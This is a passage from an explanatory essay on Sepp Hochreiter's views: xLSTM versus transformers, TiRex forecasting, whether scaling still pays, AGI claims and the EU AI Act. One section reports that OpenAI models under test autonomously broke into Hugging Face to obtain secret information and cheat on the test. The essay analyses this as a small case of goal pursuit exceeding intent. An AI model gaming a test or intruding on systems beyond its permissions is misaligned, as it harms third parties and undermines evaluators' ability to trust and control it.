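xLSTM 7B does not keep it. To make training fast, the group built the model entirely from mLSTM blocks, and the scaling-law study uses the same design. Two years after the first tests, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, confirmed what this implies. They trained small models on sequences of 128 symbols and tested them on up to 2,048. The mLSTM-only version failed all three state-tracking tasks, while an even mix of the two cells solved all three perfectly at every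 length. So the models that support the claims about cost and loss lack the ability that would make xLSTM a better reasoner, and the models that have the ability are much smaller.

Hartl and colleagues tested mixed models on real code. They trained networks of 400 million parameters in which three of 24 layers used attention and most of the others used mLSTM, with a few sLSTM layers. Given 64 attempts at each programming problem, the xLSTM version solved slightly more problems than the best alternative, but its lead shrank from 1.4 percentage points after 20 billion tokens of code to 0.9 after 100 billion. The alternatives were other low-compute architectures, so the experiment does not show how a pure transformer would have done.

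### Writing the steps down

Transformers can also get around the problem by writing intermediate steps before they answer. For parity, the model can write "odd" or "even" after each digit, so that each new note depends only on the last note and the next digit. In their work on chain of thought, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under mild assumptions about its design, a transformer can solve any recognition task that requires only a fixed, finite memory if it can write a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

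Training may fail to teach a transformer something it can do in principle. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers were trained on records of Python sessions that shuffle values around. They failed to track the state even when the records revealed it often, whereas a suitably modified linear recurrent network succeeded with few such hints. The study also gives Hochreiter some support for sLSTM in particular. Linear networks run into numerical problems when changes of state are uncertain or partly hidden, and the paper suggests testing non-linear networks next, including xLSTM. However, the shuffles used in the study are artificial.

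The proofs and games of autumn 2026 count against this. If OpenAI's models still rely mainly on attention, as seems likely, weak state tracking within a single pass has not stopped them from reasoning at a very high level, since they can write out as many steps as they need. The better argument for xLSTM is again its efficiency. Long written reasoning requires generating many tokens, which is when a fixed memory saves the most computation, and Beck and colleagues gave this as their reason for building a fast seven-billion-parameter model.

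### Rivals and scale

That model also appears to be the largest xLSTM language model the group has trained from scratch. Without a much larger one, nobody can tell whether the advantage holds at the scale of the leading systems.

Other developers have partly accepted Hochreiter's diagnosis. Hartl and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, Kimi Linear from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the American Olmo Hybrid among recent models that replace many attention layers with layers that need less computation. For those layers, the developers chose Mamba-2 or variants of Gated DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design, over xLSTM. They also kept some attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives as a reason that linear recurrent networks do worse on tasks that rely heavily on recall, because their memory is bounded.

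xLSTM is not the only architecture that can track state. Gated DeltaNet can learn to flip a bit if its update is allowed to multiply parts of the memory by negative numbers. In the tests by Hartl and colleagues, this variant scored a perfect 1.0 on parity at the training length but only 0.47 at 2,048 symbols, and it did poorly on remainders after division by five. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) explains the poor result on remainders. Counting in a cycle of five requires something like a rotation by a fifth of a turn, which takes complex numbers, while a minus sign gives only a half-turn. The mixed xLSTM did not have these problems, so it remains ahead on these tasks. *M²RNN* proposes a more direct competitor, a network that combines non-linearity and a matrix memory in the same layer.

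### TiRex and forecasting

xLSTM has done best outside language. TiRex forecasts time series, which are sequences of measurements such as electricity prices or machine temperatures, and it works on new series without further training. The original version from 2025 has only 35 million parameters and consists of sLSTM blocks, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026). Its successor, TiRex-2, mixes both kinds of cell and can take account of several related series at once. The group trained it on two H100 chips.

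Outsiders have tested the first version of TiRex and found it strong. On *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding new data, TiRex won an average of 66.8% of its head-to-head comparisons, compared with 67.1% for Amazon's Chronos-2 and 60.9% for Google's TimesFM-2.5. *Chronos-2* (2026), written by that model's developers, reports a wider gap between Chronos-2 and TiRex on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, where Chronos-2 scores 30.2, TimesFM-2.5 29.5 and TiRex 27.6.

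Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) report in *TiRex-2* that their model closes most of that gap. In their tests, it beats Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval when both are trained on matching data. On fev-bench, which has more series that depend on one another, the two models split the tasks evenly, but Chronos-2 stays 1.8 points ahead on the overall score. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) ranks Google's newer TimesFM 3.0 first in most categories, ahead of Chronos-2, but Podest and colleagues compared TiRex-2 only with version 2.5. TiRex-2 is therefore among the leading models in late 2026, but not clearly first.

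Its distinctive strength is handling long, continuous streams of data, such as readings from a factory sensor. TiRex-2 uses a constant amount of computation for each forecast update, and its accuracy held over 32 million steps in a test on artificial data. A recurrent design alone does not guarantee such stability. On a 52,392-step series of German electricity prices, *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) gives TiRex-2 a score of 65.5 with the full history, while the original TiRex, also recurrent, drops to −28.6 and would have done better with a much shorter history. The transformers in such comparisons process series far longer than those they trained on. Podest and colleagues concede that feeding them only the most recent data would narrow the gap in accuracy, though not in computation.

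## His claim that the scaling phase is over, and his answers to AGI announcements

Hochreiter expects small, specialised models such as TiRex to matter more from now on, and he explains this with a general account of how technologies develop. In his NeurIPS abstract of December 2024, he wrote that a technology passes through basic research, scale-up and industrial use. Researchers try many methods, companies scale up a few, and industry settles on a number in between because different jobs need different tools. He wrote that AI is now moving from scale-up into industrial use.

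In his slides for the November 2024 talk *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence*, which TU Wien's informatics faculty put online, he credits the scheme to an article on smart factories. He also gives dates for two older technologies, the steam engine and the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air.

| Phase | Steam engine | Haber-Bosch process |
|---|---|---|
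| Basic research | Hero (1st century) to Savery (1698) | Berthollet (1784) to Le Chatelier (1901) |
| Scale-up | Papin (1707), Newcomen (1712), Leupold (1720) | Haber (1909) |
| Industrial use | Watt, then Boulton and Watt (1788) | Bosch (1910) |

For AI, the slides put the transformer in the scale-up row and describe it as "ResNet and Attention". ResNet, a 2015 network design with shortcut connections around its layers, and attention both predate the transformer. Hochreiter therefore treats the transformer as a combination of existing ideas that happened to scale well.

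The ammonia example fits the scheme badly. Haber's 1909 apparatus stood on a laboratory bench, and Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF enlarged it. They tested thousands of catalysts, so this scale-up was rich in methods. Newcomen's engine, which Hochreiter counts as scale-up, was already pumping water out of mines. Even if both examples fit, they were picked in hindsight and could not show that AI has to follow the same course.

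He also gave no date for the change. In December 2024 he wrote that AI was "now transitioning", in the Wilhelm Exner Medal abstract of October 2025 that "we are now entering" the industrial phase, and in August 2026 that AI "is entering" it. His examples have changed along with his company's work. The 2024 slides feature industrial simulations, the 2025 abstract lists uses of time series such as predicting machine failures and energy demand, and the 2026 abstract is about robots.

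That latest version, on Maier's page, also requires robots to have both working and episodic memory. Working memory might hold where the robot just put a part down, while episodic memory might hold what happened the last time a part of that shape slipped. xLSTM's fixed-size memory suits the first job, but it is weak at exact recall over long stretches, so episodic memory probably needs a separate store.

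### The bitter lesson

Hochreiter expects the variety of industrial methods to "overcome" what he calls the "bitter lesson" of scaling up. The phrase comes from a 2019 essay about 70 years of AI research by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then general methods that could use more computation, such as search and learning, overtook those programs.

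None of this is specific to transformers. The LSTM is a general learning method, and it helped replace speech software that experts had designed piece by piece.

Hochreiter's own industrial examples also fit Sutton's lesson rather well. According to his slides, neural networks simulate particles and fluids 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than numerical methods, and handle 100 million mesh points, compared with one million for the older methods. TiRex does not need the separate model that statisticians traditionally fitted to each series. In both cases a learned model replaces what experts built by hand. Industry may well overturn only the much narrower rule that the biggest model is always the best choice.

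### Does scaling still pay?

Hochreiter has clearly claimed that scaling adds no new idea, which is different from claiming that it no longer brings worthwhile gains. In 2024 he wrote that LLMs "have not fundamentally advanced AI itself". By October 2025 he had weakened this to "have not fundamentally redefined the core of AI itself", which leaves room for a good deal of progress.

Hochreiter's announcement that the scale-up phase is ending does not rule out further improvement in large models. In February 2025 he told the news agency APA, in a report carried by stol.it, that smaller models specialised in particular tasks could now do well again. He said they don't have to "know everything by Goethe or about the Renaissance".

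They did continue. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, as measured by the organisation METR. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The proofs and puzzle games of that autumn also suggest continued progress.

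The cause of these gains is more favourable to Hochreiter. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which should know how much compute its models take to train. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

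Kaplan's article compares capability with pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores from it on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
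| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 to get further with a larger model. It predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, and OpenAI had trained o3 to reason by reinforcement learning. The evaluation settings varied, so small gaps on the index mean little, but a 12-point gap is harder to dismiss. It counts against scaling in the older sense of more parameters and more text.

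However, reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, as does letting a model reason at length before it answers, so developers were still scaling in the broader sense of the word. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) suggested in November 2026 that large-scale training in reasoning explains why OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted the method. The data are sparse, and others credit Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with the research.

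Developers have not given up on pretraining either. Radar Digital reports that, by METR's estimate, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress in measured capabilities did not speed up to match, and researchers have not agreed on why. Better text prediction may now improve capabilities less than it used to, which would support Hochreiter's claim, or the tests may no longer detect the improvement.

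It is also hard to separate algorithms from scale. A common way to divide the credit is to write

$E = A \cdot C$

where $C$ is the number of operations spent on training, $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $E$ is the effective computation that results. If $A$ and $C$ were independent, one could say how much each had contributed. But many improvements help more as training runs grow, as Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might multiply efficiency by only 1.1 in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and by 4 in a run of $10^{25}$. A laboratory that could afford only the smaller run would see a gain of 10% and might drop the idea.

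Hochreiter came close to saying this himself. When the Chinese company DeepSeek presented a strong and supposedly cheap model in early 2025, he pointed out that the company had spent a lot of money beforehand. He told APA that his side had the technology but "never the team or the computing resources" to devise and test such a model. Kaplan gives algorithms a lot of credit but still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

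Companies continue to spend on scale. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come. This spending proves only what the buyers believe, but an industry leaving its scale-up phase would not spend this way.

The claim that scaling no longer improves models is therefore wrong. The claim that scaling adds no new idea holds only in a weaker form, which is that training a larger model on more text, with nothing else changed, no longer accounts for most of the progress. Even so, the years that Hochreiter describes as poor in methods produced large-scale reasoning training, a real advance in what AI can do. His description fits the choice of architecture much better than the choice of training method.

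### How far off is AGI?

stol.it's report of February 2025 paraphrases Hochreiter as saying that AGI is still *ein gutes Stück* away, "a good way off". He named no year.

That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". Barfield (2025) reports both remarks in *Startups and academics clash* and notes that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Amodei's is the only one of the three with a date, though "could" and "as early as" make it hard to refute.

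In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. It was his second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). He had based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

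According to AGI Society, neither man gave a definition or a test. The technology publisher heise found experts who contradicted OpenAI, but heise online's *Was AGI eigentlich ist* (2026) ("What AGI actually is") describes the dispute as more about what the term should mean than about technology. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to these criteria in his reply to Huang.

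If AGI means any mental work a person can do at a computer, "a good way off" now looks too pessimistic, and Amodei's date looks fairly accurate. But Hochreiter set a broader standard, AI that matches human abilities in general, and nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra can match the physical ones.

Hochreiter does not seem to have answered any of these forecasts by name in the press. His August 2026 interviews came out before Huang and Brockman spoke, and in *trend* he discussed AI's powers and dangers only in general terms.

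### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most heated part of that interview concerned an incident in July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. A week later OpenAI said its models were responsible. ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both companies' accounts. While OpenAI was testing the models, they broke into the platform to get secret information that would let them cheat on the test. The company said they had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent and called it "quite mind-blowing" that this had happened autonomously.

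Hochreiter dismissed the story as a PR stunt and told Judex that it resembled the time OpenAI had called an earlier model too dangerous to release. Other researchers share his general suspicion. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told AFP in 2025 that companies with large investments to recover present their products as too dangerous for anyone else to operate.

The order of events makes a stunt unlikely in this case. The victim reported the intrusion first, before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI then had to admit that it had lost control of its own test. Hochreiter did not have the full record when he spoke. The magazine trend (2026) presented the issue containing his interview on 13 August, and OpenAI published its official report on the failures about two weeks later (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*).

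Hochreiter and OpenAI hardly disagree on the mechanism. He said that AI does not start working without an instruction, and OpenAI said that the models were pursuing a goal its test had set. Hochreiter thought the outcome would have been different if the prompt had ruled certain things out. He also argued that developers tell these systems to be friendly and helpful, which would conflict with describing a malicious hack. Both points assume that written instructions reliably restrain a model, and someone would still have to think of every forbidden step in advance.

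Judex also asked about the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. "I don't see that at all", Hochreiter answered. He said that AI is a technology like the car or the computer, and that it is people who kill people. People can also raise a child to be a criminal, he said, but then they are to blame. His remark that AI has no will of its own comes from this answer.

The usual reply is that a system without a will can still do serious harm if it pursues a goal further than anyone intended. Barfield retells the standard example of an imagined AI told to make paperclips, which turns all available matter into paperclips and, without malice, gets rid of the people who might switch it off. If OpenAI's account is right, the break-in was a very small case of the same pattern, since breaking into another company was only a means to a good test result. This does not make extinction likely, and many further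 steps lie between a hacked platform and a catastrophe. But people who worry about extinction have this kind of goal pursuit in mind, and Hochreiter's argument about will does not address it.

He does fear that AI will confirm people's prejudices and cut them off from reality, help manipulate elections, and be controlled by American and Chinese companies. Chatbots trained mostly on American texts pass on American views and morals, he said, and Europe could lose its cultural knowledge unless someone feeds it into the models. He thinks the fear of mass unemployment is unjustified and expects AI to create more jobs than it removes.

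### The AI Act's threshold

Hochreiter wants rules for AI, but only once people are familiar with it. He told Judex that he had exchanged many emails with members of the European Parliament when the EU's AI Act was new, and that they had no idea what AI was. He objects that the Act's definition of AI, a system that turns an input into an output by complex calculations, also covers the sine function. He also complained that lawmakers had defined general-purpose AI as something trained with $10^{23}$ operations.

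This is not quite accurate, because the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. The number comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which use it, together with the ability to generate text, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

His objection to counting operations is still reasonable. Kaplan argues, in Radar Digital's summary, that computation has become an insufficient guide to what a model can do. Hochreiter also has a practical interest in where the line falls. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, and for xLSTM 7B this gives

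$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (2.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{22}$

which is only just below the threshold.

### Other sceptics

Most academics shared Hochreiter's doubts about scaling in early 2025. Barfield reports that in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that academics and companies disagree because people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies. The survey predates the gains of 2026, and it is unclear whether "current approaches" includes the reasoning training that followed.

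The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025 to found his own company. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that LLMs would never reach humanlike intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thinks LLMs have succeeded "because language is easy" but lack a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, and he wants to learn one from video. His criticism resembles Hochreiter's example of the plastic bag, and like Hochreiter, he has a company built around his proposed solution.

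Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is harder to class as a seller or a sceptic. He leads one of the largest efforts to scale LLMs, yet he said at Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and thought it might take "one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he listed included learning from few examples, continuous learning, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning. Hochreiter's list for robots also includes long-term memory. The gap in reasoning had become much smaller by the autumn.

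In German-speaking research, the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg takes a related position. In September 2026, he argued in hpd's *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“* ("Today's AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands") that machines cannot develop real autonomy without roots in a physical and social environment.

Even Altman has said that he would bet on a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, to know how to build AGI. That reading goes a little too far, because someone can expect a better architecture and still think that the present one will reach AGI, only more slowly or at greater cost. The remark does support Hochreiter's view that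 the transformer is not the final architecture. Altman did not claim to have found its successor, and he proposed to look for it with the help of AI.
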